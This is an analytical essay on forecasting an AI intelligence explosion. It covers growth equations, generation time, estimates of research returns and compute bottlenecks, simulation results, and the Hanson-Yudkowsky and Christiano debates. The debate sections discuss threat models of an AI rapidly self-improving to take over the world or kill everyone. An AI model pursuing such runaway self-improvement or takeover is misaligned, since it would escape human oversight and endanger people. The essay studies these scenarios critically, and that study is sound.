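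*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives general conditions for whether A reaches infinity in finite time. If dA/dt is always at least aA^p, with a > 0 and p > 1, A reaches infinity within a time of A₀^(1−p) / (a(p−1)), where A₀ is its starting level. A stays finite at every finite time if dA/dt is never more than aA^p, where p ≤ 1 and a is bounded. In the model above, p is 1+λ−β.

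As long as modellers raise A to a fixed power, any growth that outpaces every exponential must reach infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a consequence of the formula they chose. His counterexample is:

dA/dt = kA log A

With a suitable k, A squares every year, going from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. A eventually overtakes any exponential but remains finite on every date.

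The two formulas differ in whether A reaches infinity in a finite time. If A grows at rate f(A), a small gain dA takes time dA/f(A). The sum of these times as A goes to infinity is finite when f(A) is A raised to a power above 1, but infinite when f(A) is A log A.

A log A could plausibly arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of that number, because ideas spill over between them. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the technological singularity, preferred this form because it avoids infinite knowledge in a finite world. Ord thinks it is possible but fragile, since a small amount of fishing out or stepping on toes would change the result.

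Data from a limited range can't reliably distinguish a growth rate of A log A from one of A^1.1. As A rises from a thousand to a million, the first rate increases 2,000-fold and the second 1,995-fold. Yet only the second makes A reach infinity in a finite time.

Jafari and colleagues propose that companies track how steeply the speed of improvement rises with capability, and certify safety or raise an alarm depending on the slope. Their theorem is sound, but its condition has to hold at every higher level of capability, including levels no AI has reached, so the companies' measurements can't establish that it holds. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the formula, measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity. He still counts an exponent above 1 as some evidence for a singularity.

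### Generation time

All of these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately sped up work on the next. In practice, a company has to design, train and deploy a better system before that system can help develop the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time.

If every generation takes the same time, A can't reach infinity by any date, because only finitely many generations fit before that date and each adds a finite amount. In a continuous model where A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per six months, A reaches infinity after exactly six months. If A instead grows in six-month generations, each adding A², it is only 2 after the first generation. It then rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after two and a half years, 3,263,442, which is extraordinarily fast growth but still finite.

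A shrinking doubling time doesn't imply a singularity. If A starts at 10 and squares once a year, its average doubling time is 3.6 months in the first year and 1.8 months in the second, and it halves every year after that. But each squaring still takes a year, so A is finite at any given time.

Generation times might also shrink. Ord proves that A then reaches infinity on a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If both conditions hold, infinitely many generations fit before some date, and their gains carry A past every finite level. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations fit before any given date, so A is still finite then. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below some finite limit.

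The first condition is stricter than it may look. Generations lasting 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on add up to two years. If the nth generation instead takes 12/n months, the generations last 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, which also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. This second pattern would produce no singularity however large the gains were, whereas the first would produce one even if each generation added only 1 to A.

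In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an early version of the "speed explosion" that Chalmers later discussed. In this model, AI keeps Moore's law going and each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last. The model satisfies both of Ord's conditions, but it omits "fishing out", the depletion of easy improvements that has made Moore's law ever harder to sustain.

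The roboticist Hans Moravec found that infinitely many generations of machines can fit into a finite time even if their speed grows more slowly than exponentially. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the generations take 2 years, 6 months, about 2.7 months and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. If the nth is only n times as fast, the total grows without limit.

Training runs can also limit how quickly new generations arrive. In one version of their model, Davidson and Houlden assume that a company uses part of its efficiency gains to shorten training, so that training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles. In the accelerating column of the table, this would raise the time for ten doublings only from 2.9 to 3.1 years. But the company can keep shortening training at this rate indefinitely only if training can become arbitrarily short.

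Ord thinks that is very unlikely. Some loops, such as developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology, take decades, and improving pretraining takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffolding, the software that surrounds the model and connects it to tools, in seconds, but such changes improve only a small part of the system, and the AI would probably soon run out of them.

He finds it plausible that an explosion would have several phases. Growth would accelerate as AI took over more of the research and shortened each generation, then settle into a much faster exponential once generations could get no shorter, and finally level off.

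### From the model to the world

Ord's theorem is as certain as other theorems with short proofs, but it describes infinite sequences of numbers. No company will build infinitely many generations of AI, so nobody could observe whether both conditions hold. The theorem does show that acceleration alone is not enough for a singularity and that generation time is worth measuring. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

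A proof that there will be no singularity wouldn't rule out a fast takeoff, and neither would a physical limit on computing speed. If generation time fell to a minimum of one week, and each generation doubled the software's efficiency, a thousand-fold improvement would take ten weeks. Ord adds that AI could make research ten times as fast, with no acceleration after that jump.

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Modellers typically expect their equations to fit for a while and then fail, as an exponential curve fits the early growth of a population before food or space runs out. A model with a singularity could be wrong about the last month before its asymptote and still give good predictions for the two years before that. Its accuracy over those two years depends on how far AI is from its limits when the acceleration begins, which none of these theorems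 specifies.

### Efficiency and intelligence

The step L = CA works because A measures efficiency, and there is no similar rule for intelligence. Strictly, the model describes what Ord calls an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", in which a company keeps adding researchers who are no cleverer than the first.

Ord regards this as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would when that was more productive. But the bound depends on the rest of the model being right, and growth in efficiency would not necessarily bring ability in every field. Much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks with answers that a computer can check. Ord doubts that current methods would succeed in fields without such answers, even with unlimited computing power.

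Eth and Davidson count an improvement in capability as one doubling of software if it helps AI research as much as doubling the number of copies would. This lets the model include capability without changing the equation, but someone has to estimate how many average researchers a better one is worth. The estimate matters a great deal, because Eth and Davidson think new capabilities have been much more important than gains in efficiency.

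As with chess ratings, the choice of scale affects what counts as acceleration. It matters less for a singularity, because if A passes every finite level by some date, so does log A. But a singularity can disappear on a scale that has a maximum. If an AI system's error rate falls steadily and reaches zero on 1 June, the average number of tasks it completes between errors goes to infinity on that date, while its success rate reaches 100 per cent.

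Ord warns that METR's time horizon, a widely used measure based on how long a task takes a human expert, behaves somewhat like the number of tasks between errors. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work in METR's tests. A system could achieve that and still be poor at learning from a few examples or having original ideas, because the tests don't measure those abilities.

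## How much do the results depend on quantities that are poorly measured?

Forecasts from these equations depend most on four quantities: the returns to research (r), how far plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce computing power, how much research speeds up when AI takes it over, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Forecasters have to estimate all four from years when people did the research, or guess.

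### Returns to research

Researchers usually estimate r by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort over the same years. If efficiency doubles three times while cumulative effort doubles twice, r is 1.5. Eth and Davidson made this comparison in March 2025, using rates of progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science, with the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than effort was growing, which would put r above 1.

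Other estimates fall on both sides of 1. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI collected them, along with his own, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Two are by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who wrote *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* for the research group Epoch AI.

| Estimate | Main data | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
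| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |

Four of the six ranges include both accelerating and slowing progress. Research effort is hard to measure because a company's staff numbers leave out the ideas it borrows from universities and rivals. Efficiency is also hard to measure because it grows at different rates on different tasks.

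A modeller also has to adjust past data for a future in which AI does the research and the stock of chips is fixed. Davidson and Houlden start from an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also yields more capable AI, and raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after a model's main training. They then lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get bigger machines on which to make new, easy discoveries, and to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen as a field matures.

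Each step is reasonable, but the answer is sensitive to all of them. The doubling, for example, is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. With the other steps unchanged, the lower figure gives an r of about 1.02 and the higher about 1.5. With no adjustment for capability, r would be about 0.6 and progress would slow down.

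### The initial speed-up

Even if r is below 1, a large enough initial speed-up could produce a fast takeoff. Davidson and Houlden imagine AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. A company with this AI would have 900 times as much research labour but the same number of chips.

Five AI researchers guessed how much this would speed up AI progress as a whole. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so they doubled the mean to 10 for software alone. When the same five people estimated each source of the speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied a speed-up of 28 times.

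In interviews for *AI 2027*, a scenario of a fast takeoff, researchers thought that they would progress 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of their computing power. With some further assumptions, this implies a speed-up by a factor of about 21. Davidson and Houlden's own equation gives 15, the product of 2.8 for the extra copies and 5.5 for faster thinking.

The model uses a range of 2 to 32 for the initial speed-up, with a median of 8. The median is set below the estimates of 10, 15, 21 and 28, partly because weaker AI might already have found the easiest improvements before full automation. Two of these estimates come from the same five people, which weakens their apparent agreement, and nobody interviewed had ever worked with 900 times as much labour. Doubling the initial speed-up in the model makes the whole intelligence explosion happen twice as fast.

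### The compute bottleneck

The initial speed-up depends partly on whether researchers can make up for a lack of computing power, for instance by designing experiments more carefully. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When computing power is fixed, extra labour can keep raising research output if σ is above 1, but only up to a ceiling if σ is below 1.

The height of the ceiling depends strongly on σ. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes a case in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would speed up software progress only about 30-fold, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.83. If labour and computing power start out equally important, a σ of 0.5 lowers the ceiling to 2, while 0.9 raises it to 512. Epoch AI said at the time that it knew of no good estimate of how strongly the two inputs depend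 on each other.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute computing power for employees, based on how the companies react to prices. When computing power becomes cheaper relative to salaries, a company that can easily make this substitution should buy much more computing power per employee. Their data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

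Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that computing power and labour substitute for each other easily. But as AI models grow, an experiment close to the size of the largest model needs more computing power. They therefore ran a second version that counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could run with its computing power, and this gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless they also get more experiments.

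The two versions give different results because a unit of computation became much cheaper relative to wages, while a frontier experiment became more expensive. The difference held in most of the checks, such as leaving out 2024 or using only DeepMind, which had the best wage data. But a different way of calculating the price of computing power lowered the baseline estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1, although the margin of error includes 1.

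The data on computing power are also sparse. Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing power for research as for training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. They admit that this could make the frontier estimate badly wrong, because it in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

Eth and Davidson doubt that experiments would be a firm barrier, because better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments need. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company might run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips. This doesn't help in Whitfill and Wu's frontier version, because better algorithms also increase the effective size of the frontier model that the experiments have to match. So the disagreement is largely about whether small experiments can show what will work at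 the largest scale.

### The distance to the limits of software

Bottlenecks affect the pace of progress, and the limits of software determine the total progress possible. Davidson and Houlden estimate that, once AI has automated the research, software could become 10^6 to 10^16 times as efficient. That much progress would take 6 to 16 years at recent rates.

They reached this range in two stages. First, if the first such AI takes 10^28 computing operations to train, and a person's brain performs about 10^24 in thirty years of learning, then human learning is about 10,000 times as efficient. Allowing for uncertainty, they widened this to between 100 and a million times. They then listed seven ways in which AI might learn more efficiently than people, including 10 to 100,000 times from having more data, 3 to 300 times from better data, and 3 to 30 times from a fundamentally better learning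 algorithm. Multiplying the seven low figures gives roughly 10^4, and multiplying the seven high ones gives roughly 10^14. They cut the higher total to 10^10, partly because some of the gains might overlap.

Several of these numbers are guesses by people with relevant expertise, and no known physical limit would hold the gain from a better learning algorithm to a factor of 30 instead of 3,000. After readers pressed him on this, Davidson agreed that the true uncertainty was much larger than the range implied, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic intelligence explosions.

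This concession affects one of the paper's main conclusions. Davidson and Houlden say that AI progress could easily average more than 3 times its recent pace over a year, and might exceed 10 times, but will not reach 30 times without a major change in how AI works. They estimate that thirty years of progress in one year would require a 10^30-fold improvement, but their range stops at 10^16. The simulation could not have produced that outcome, so its results are not evidence against it.

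### What the simulation adds

Davidson and Houlden combined their estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with inputs drawn at random. The initial speed-up ranged from 2 to 32, r from 0.4 to 3.6, and the distance to the limits from 6 to 16 years of progress. A fourth input, ranging from 0.15 to 0.6, determined how much faster research goes when more researchers work in parallel. They used a log-uniform distribution for every input except the distance, so a speed-up between 2 and 4 was as likely as one between 16 and 32.

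| Progress at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

The years in the left-hand column count progress from software and computing power together. Because the simulation holds computing power fixed, three years of overall progress means six years of software progress. Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which companies have to retrain their models from scratch, and none of the four results changed by more than two percentage points.

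These forecasts apply only if AI has fully automated the research and nobody slows it down to check for safety or legal problems. They also depend directly on the ranges chosen for the inputs. When r is log-uniform between 0.4 and 3.6, progress at first accelerates in 58 per cent of runs, because that is how often r exceeds 1. An equally wide range centred on 0.9 would have reduced that share to 45 per cent. The simulation is useful for working out what a set of beliefs implies, but it doesn't provide evidence for them.

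### Splitting efficiency from capability

Davidson and Houlden's model treats many weaker researchers as equivalent to one strong researcher. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

His own model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a given stock of chips produces on those tasks. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. Efficiency gains alone are not enough because the tasks that still need people slow the rest of the research. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same chips over more tasks without gaining any AI labour.

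Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and the number of researchers 2.4-fold. Comparing the two on a logarithmic scale gives returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

He measures capability by METR's time horizon. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, so AI does a larger share of research as its horizon grows. How much larger depends on how working hours are divided between short and long tasks. He calculates from the times people took on METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. After removing the horizon growth that came from more computing power, he estimates returns to capability of 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

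The 60 per cent figure comes from only 15 tasks, the ones that took people more than four hours. Including every task longer than an hour would lower it to about 30 per cent and reduce the central estimate of the returns to about 1.4, which is still above 1.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of his six inputs. Efficiency passed its threshold in 56 per cent of them, capability in 85 per cent, and both in 49 per cent. He warns that the 49 per cent figure is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy to support a precise estimate.

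He also calculated how much of the uncertainty about the outcome would disappear if researchers learned the true value of one input. Learning the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 per cent of it, and learning the growth rate of research effort would remove 11 per cent. None of the other four inputs would remove more than 2 per cent by itself. The rest of the uncertainty comes from combinations of inputs. An explosion occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

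Tadepalli's figure for efficiency growth is an average of four estimates. Three are 2.5-fold, 2.7-fold and 3.2-fold a year. The fourth is about 1.1-fold, because it counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of computing power. Leaving out the fourth would raise the estimated returns to efficiency from 1.07 to about 1.26, and using it alone would lower them to about 0.1.

The model leaves out computing power for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. It also leaves out complete automation of research and an explosion driven by AI with better judgement than any human about which research to pursue. Limited computing power might make an explosion less likely than his results suggest, and superhuman judgement could make one more likely.

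### Chance, even with known parameters

Even if researchers knew all these numbers exactly, they could not name the date of an explosion, because discoveries come at unpredictable times. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which each improvement multiplies the level of software by a fixed factor. The wait for the next improvement is random, but gets shorter on average as the software gets better. An explosion, in this model, is the moment when software becomes infinitely good.

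One model uses, for illustration, an r of about 1.39 from the September 2026 paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* and an initial pace of roughly one doubling every four and a half months. In this model, randomness changes the date of the explosion but not whether it happens. The spread of dates depends on whether progress comes in many small steps or a few large ones.

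| Each improvement multiplies software by | Average date | 90 per cent range | Improvements needed to detect acceleration | Average time left by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 | 130 | 10.1 months |
| 1.1 | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 | 30 | 5.6 months |
| 2 | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 | 9 | 1.7 months |
| 10 | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 | 5 | 0.3 months |

The last two columns describe an observer who has to decide whether progress is accelerating or merely exponential, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error either way. If improvements are small, the observer can tell while more than half of the expected time to the explosion remains. If each improvement doubles the level of software, the observer has to wait for nine of them. By then software is at 512 times its starting level, and the explosion is on average less than two months away.

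A real observer would do worse than the one Li and colleagues assume, who sees every improvement and knows both the initial pace and exactly how strong the acceleration would be. They suggest, but have not proved, that an observer who didn't know the initial pace would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. They also say that the size of an improvement in their model has no direct counterpart in real data, so nobody can say which row of the table is closest to the truth.

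Chance affects the timing of the explosion however close it is. When each improvement doubles the level of software, the time left before the explosion averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90 per cent range of 2.1 to 7.1. These multiples stay the same as the explosion approaches, so a forecaster's error shrinks in months but not as a proportion of the time left.

Uncertainty about r spreads the dates much further. Li and colleagues fitted a distribution to a published 90 per cent interval for r, 0.73 to 2.09, which gave a 74 per cent chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is about 17 months, but the wait has a 15 per cent chance of exceeding five years and a 7 per cent chance of exceeding ten. The average wait is infinite because r could be so close to 1 that acceleration takes an extremely long time to build up.

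### Why more simulation doesn't cover the rest

All of these ranges express parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers that go into a model. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has the right form or includes the right causes. A Monte Carlo simulation accounts for parameter uncertainty by trying many values, but it uses the same equations every time. Davidson and Houlden's simulation sets σ to exactly 1 in every run. This value lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, and it means that scarce computing power can't impose a hard ceiling in the simulation.

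Whitfill and Wu estimate σ with two versions of a model. The estimates are 2.68 apart, but their standard errors are 0.34 and 0.18, so the choice of version creates much more uncertainty than the standard errors capture. Someone who saw only one version would think they knew σ fairly well. More data of the same kind could shrink both standard errors without showing which version was right.

More random draws don't help either. With 200,000 draws, the sampling error in Tadepalli's 49 per cent is only about a tenth of a percentage point. But suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that experiments are a severe bottleneck, gives an explosion a 5 per cent chance in that case, and accepts 49 per cent otherwise. Her overall probability is 0.6 × 0.49 + 0.4 × 0.05, or about 31 per cent. Another forecaster gives the same 40 per cent chance to superhuman research judgement being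 decisive, puts an explosion at 80 per cent in that case, and also accepts 49 per cent otherwise. His overall probability is about 61 per cent. They differ by 30 points even though they agree about every parameter in Tadepalli's model.

Some changes to a model have effects that no choice of parameters could reproduce. When Li and colleagues added a fixed delay between making an improvement and using it, software never became infinitely good in finite time, whatever the value of r. Growth was still very fast. With a three-month delay and the same r of 1.39, the number of doublings achieved would itself double about every six months.

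No one can list all the causes that a model ought to include. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) allows for possible shortages of human labour, of data, and of computing power for experiments, training and running AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that they leave out radically new forms of progress and the possibility that current methods stop working soon after AI automates research. They conclude that they underestimate the chance of extreme results in both directions.

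Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems because the models share data. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of r starts from Epoch AI's work on computer vision, which is also one of the four sources for Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency growth. An error in that work would bias both results in the same direction.

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence. Whitfill and Wu hope to measure σ with randomised trials. A company could, for example, give some research teams less computing power than others and compare their progress. The results would be much better evidence than 27 observations of what companies chose to buy. But such a trial might vary the ratio of labour to computing power by a factor of ten, whereas the AI in Davidson and Houlden's scenario would raise it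 900-fold on the first day. Forecasters would still need a formula to extend the results that far.

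## Should forecasters reason from past cases or from mechanisms?

To choose a formula for extending results that far, forecasters have to decide what would stay the same once AI did the research. Forecasters who take the outside view look at similar past cases, while those who take the inside view reason from the causes they can see in the current case.

Reasoning from past cases (the outside view) usually works better for ordinary projects. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes experiments in which people predicted when they would finish their Christmas shopping. People predicted more accurately when they recalled when they had finished last year than when they imagined doing the shopping, and the more detail they imagined, the more optimistic and less accurate they became. But this method needs similar past cases, and no AI takeoff has happened yet.

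### The 2008 debate

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would take over the world. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the posts. ("Foom" is their word for a sudden, very large rise in an AI's ability.)

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that plans to secretly use its tools to improve one another until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come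 from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop had been too weak, because better tools did little to improve the minds designing them. Both explanations fit the case, but they have different implications for AI. If Hanson is right, a small team with a self-improving AI would also run short of insights. That is less of a problem for a company that can run millions of AI researchers, since it might produce the thousands of small insights itself.

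Hanson's own forecast came from a much longer record. He saw long periods of steady growth interrupted by a few shifts to a much faster rate, which came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He inferred that another shift might already be due, that it would take a few years at most, and that the economy would then double every week to every month. So reasoning from past cases can also lead to a forecast of fast change.

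Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if this pattern failed to continue, and Hanson put the probability of its failing at between a quarter and a half. He was far more confident that a single hand-coded AI would not go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance of that at less than 1 per cent, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. He later said his figure covered only a single AI that suddenly took over the world and was hostile to people, and added that even a 1 per cent risk was serious. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, he took much the same position, calling it "quite unlikely" that one team's AI could go from tiny to world-dominating within a few weeks.

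According to Hanson's summary, he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that long-term trends were only weak evidence about the future. They disagreed about which general concepts to trust. Hanson relied on ones that economists had used to explain many episodes of growth, whereas Yudkowsky relied on ones that he had developed himself and few others had adopted. Hanson's preference is a sensible precaution, because it is easier to invent a concept that fits one conclusion than one that fits many unrelated events.

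### The weak inside view

Yudkowsky defended his method in the post "The Weak Inside View", which divides forecasting problems into three kinds. When every part of a system is precisely predictable, as with the path of a moon rocket, engineers can calculate a result that nobody has seen before. When a problem resembles many earlier ones, the outside view is best. But when the underlying causes have changed, people can't agree on which past cases are similar. A forecaster then has to reason from the causes and draw only loose conclusions, and only when the arguments heavily favor one side.

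His main example was Moore's law. In 2008 he would not have bet against someone who extended the trend to 2015. But he did not trust the trend to continue unchanged past the arrival of superintelligence, because human engineers had produced it and would no longer be doing the work. He thought chips ought to improve faster if minds that ran a million times as fast replaced the engineers, and he would be "downright indignant" if progress slowed instead. But he didn't think his theory could show that the doubling time would halve, or even that growth would still be exponential.

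This is a good argument that faster researchers would speed up research, other things being equal, but it doesn't show by how much. A mind that does a year's thinking in 31 seconds would still have to wait for a factory to make the chip it had designed. A tenfold speed-up and a thousandfold one would both fit Yudkowsky's prediction but would produce very different takeoffs.

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions from December 2008, he wrote that a foom, if it happened at all, would probably be fast by human standards, but that his main argument would still hold if it took two years. *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, from the same month, gives his reason for expecting speed. On a scale where each step multiplies the time by ten, the range from a week to a century is narrow, so an AI's self-improvement will probably take either less than a week or more than a century. An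 AI that took more than a century would lose to a faster one.

The answer depends heavily on where the scale starts and ends. Yudkowsky mentioned a scale from the Planck time, an extremely short interval in physics, to the age of the universe. That covers about 61 powers of ten, and the range from a week to a century takes up fewer than four of them. If each power of ten is equally likely, the chance of landing in this range is about 6 per cent. But no AI could redesign itself in a Planck time, and on a scale from one hour to a thousand years, the same method gives 54 per cent. Yudkowsky himself called the version with the wider scale "pretty naive", and it would make his own two-year case improbable.

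### Returns on cognitive investment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* was an attempt to make such arguments easier to test. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down a curve showing how much improvement a given amount of thinking produces, and then say which historical facts would contradict it. He borrowed k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron in a reactor produces. In AI, it stands loosely for how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

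| Returns | Yudkowsky's name | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| k below 1 | Intelligence fizzle | Each gain costs exponentially more computing power, and AI remains too expensive to replace most skilled workers |
| k slightly above 1 | Intelligence combustion | Growth speeds up gradually as AI does more of the world's work |
| k far above 1 | Intelligence explosion | One AI improves itself rapidly, without waiting for new chip factories |

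The reactor comparison also shows that k alone doesn't determine the speed. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived after a delay, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. With the same k and no delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The equivalent delay in AI is the generation time, which Ord still considered neglected in 2026.

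Yudkowsky hoped to use history to rule out some of the curves, but the historical examples conflict. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, which suggests that improvements did not become steeply harder to evolve. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet one measure of productivity growth in the United States fell from 0.75 per cent a year before the 1970s to 0.25 per cent afterwards.

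With so many past cases to choose from, people can pick the ones that support their views. One person compares AI to the invention of farming, another to the origin of life, and a third to failed predictions that the world would end in 2012. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis". He argued that all the cases are facts about the same world, so a good theory should explain all of them, including their differences.

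He supported this with the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. But when the US Federal Reserve tried to exploit this by tolerating more inflation, employers and workers came to expect higher inflation, and the relationship changed. Lucas concluded that predicting the effect of a new policy requires a model of how people make decisions, because a pattern observed under the old policy may not last. Similarly, a trend that human researchers produced might not last once AI replaces them.

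Chip research is an example of how the proposal could work. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times. Research effort grew eighteen-fold over the same period, which is just over four doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives returns to research of about 5, which is strong evidence against a theory that puts returns to chip research below 1 in those years.

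The record for software is much less decisive. Yudkowsky suggested that any regular curve steep enough to prevent an intelligence explosion would also imply, falsely, that human engineers could make only slower-than-exponential progress. His argument would be right if the number of engineers had stayed the same, but it grew. With returns of 0.83, the central estimate from computer chess, an exponentially growing workforce produces exponential progress, but progress by an AI workforce on a fixed stock of chips would slow down. Past progress can therefore look the same whether or not an explosion is possible.

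Economists and AI researchers have since carried out part of Yudkowsky's programme. In the models based on Jones's law, each position is a curve and r plays roughly the role of k. Several groups have estimated r from data, but their estimates don't settle whether it is above 1. Most of the models also count researchers as equally able. The separate returns to larger, faster and better-designed minds, which Yudkowsky wanted to know, remain largely unmeasured.

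He thought that an AI would need to be much better than an improved version of the design software of the time to start an intelligence explosion, but significantly less able than a very fast team of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. He said this estimate came mostly from ignorance. He also expected a superintelligence to find opportunities that people had not imagined, which would make its returns higher than any human estimate. But he admitted that if this was false, he didn't know how anyone could find out. A forecaster should give such an argument limited weight, because it would sound equally convincing in a world where no such opportunities existed.

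### Smooth trends and sudden jumps

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano discussed some of the same questions in 2021, although Christiano accepted that an intelligence explosion was likely. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly weaker one. Powerful AI would be so valuable that companies would invest heavily in it and put each advance to use. The weaker system would therefore already have transformed the economy, and economic output would double over a four-year period before it doubled in a single year.

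Yudkowsky replied that a small difference in design can have an enormous effect. Chimpanzees have most of the brain structures that people have, but far less than a tenth of humanity's impact on the world. No currency with 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas launched a year earlier and processed a tenth as many transactions. He also expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep weaker AI from transforming the economy, so that growth would stay at around 5 per cent a year until an AI was powerful enough to kill everyone.

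Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers do try to make their systems useful. He argued that qualities people work on directly tend to improve steadily. Yudkowsky thought the example still showed that a fairly small change to a brain can bring a huge gain in general ability, whatever evolution was selecting for.

Christiano's objection greatly weakens the example as a forecast, because companies test and sell many intermediate systems that evolution had no reason to produce. The example still has some value, because Yudkowsky needs only one jump to be possible, and heavy investment makes a jump less likely without ruling it out. AI Impacts, a research group, reports that Hanson, who disagrees with Yudkowsky, would be influenced by signs of important architectural differences between human and primate brains, or by more examples of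 single innovations that greatly improved a system.

Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on bets that would test their views, although they eventually made one about the mathematics olympiad. They expected similar developments over the next several years, because Christiano's economic boom was some way off and Yudkowsky's jump would come only near the end. They also needed to agree on what to measure. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program unveiled in January 2016, broke the trend in playing strength even though most of its techniques already existed. Yudkowsky predicted that after any jump, people would be able to find earlier systems that seemed to lead up to it. A bet on "smooth progress" is therefore hard to settle unless both sides name the measure in advance.

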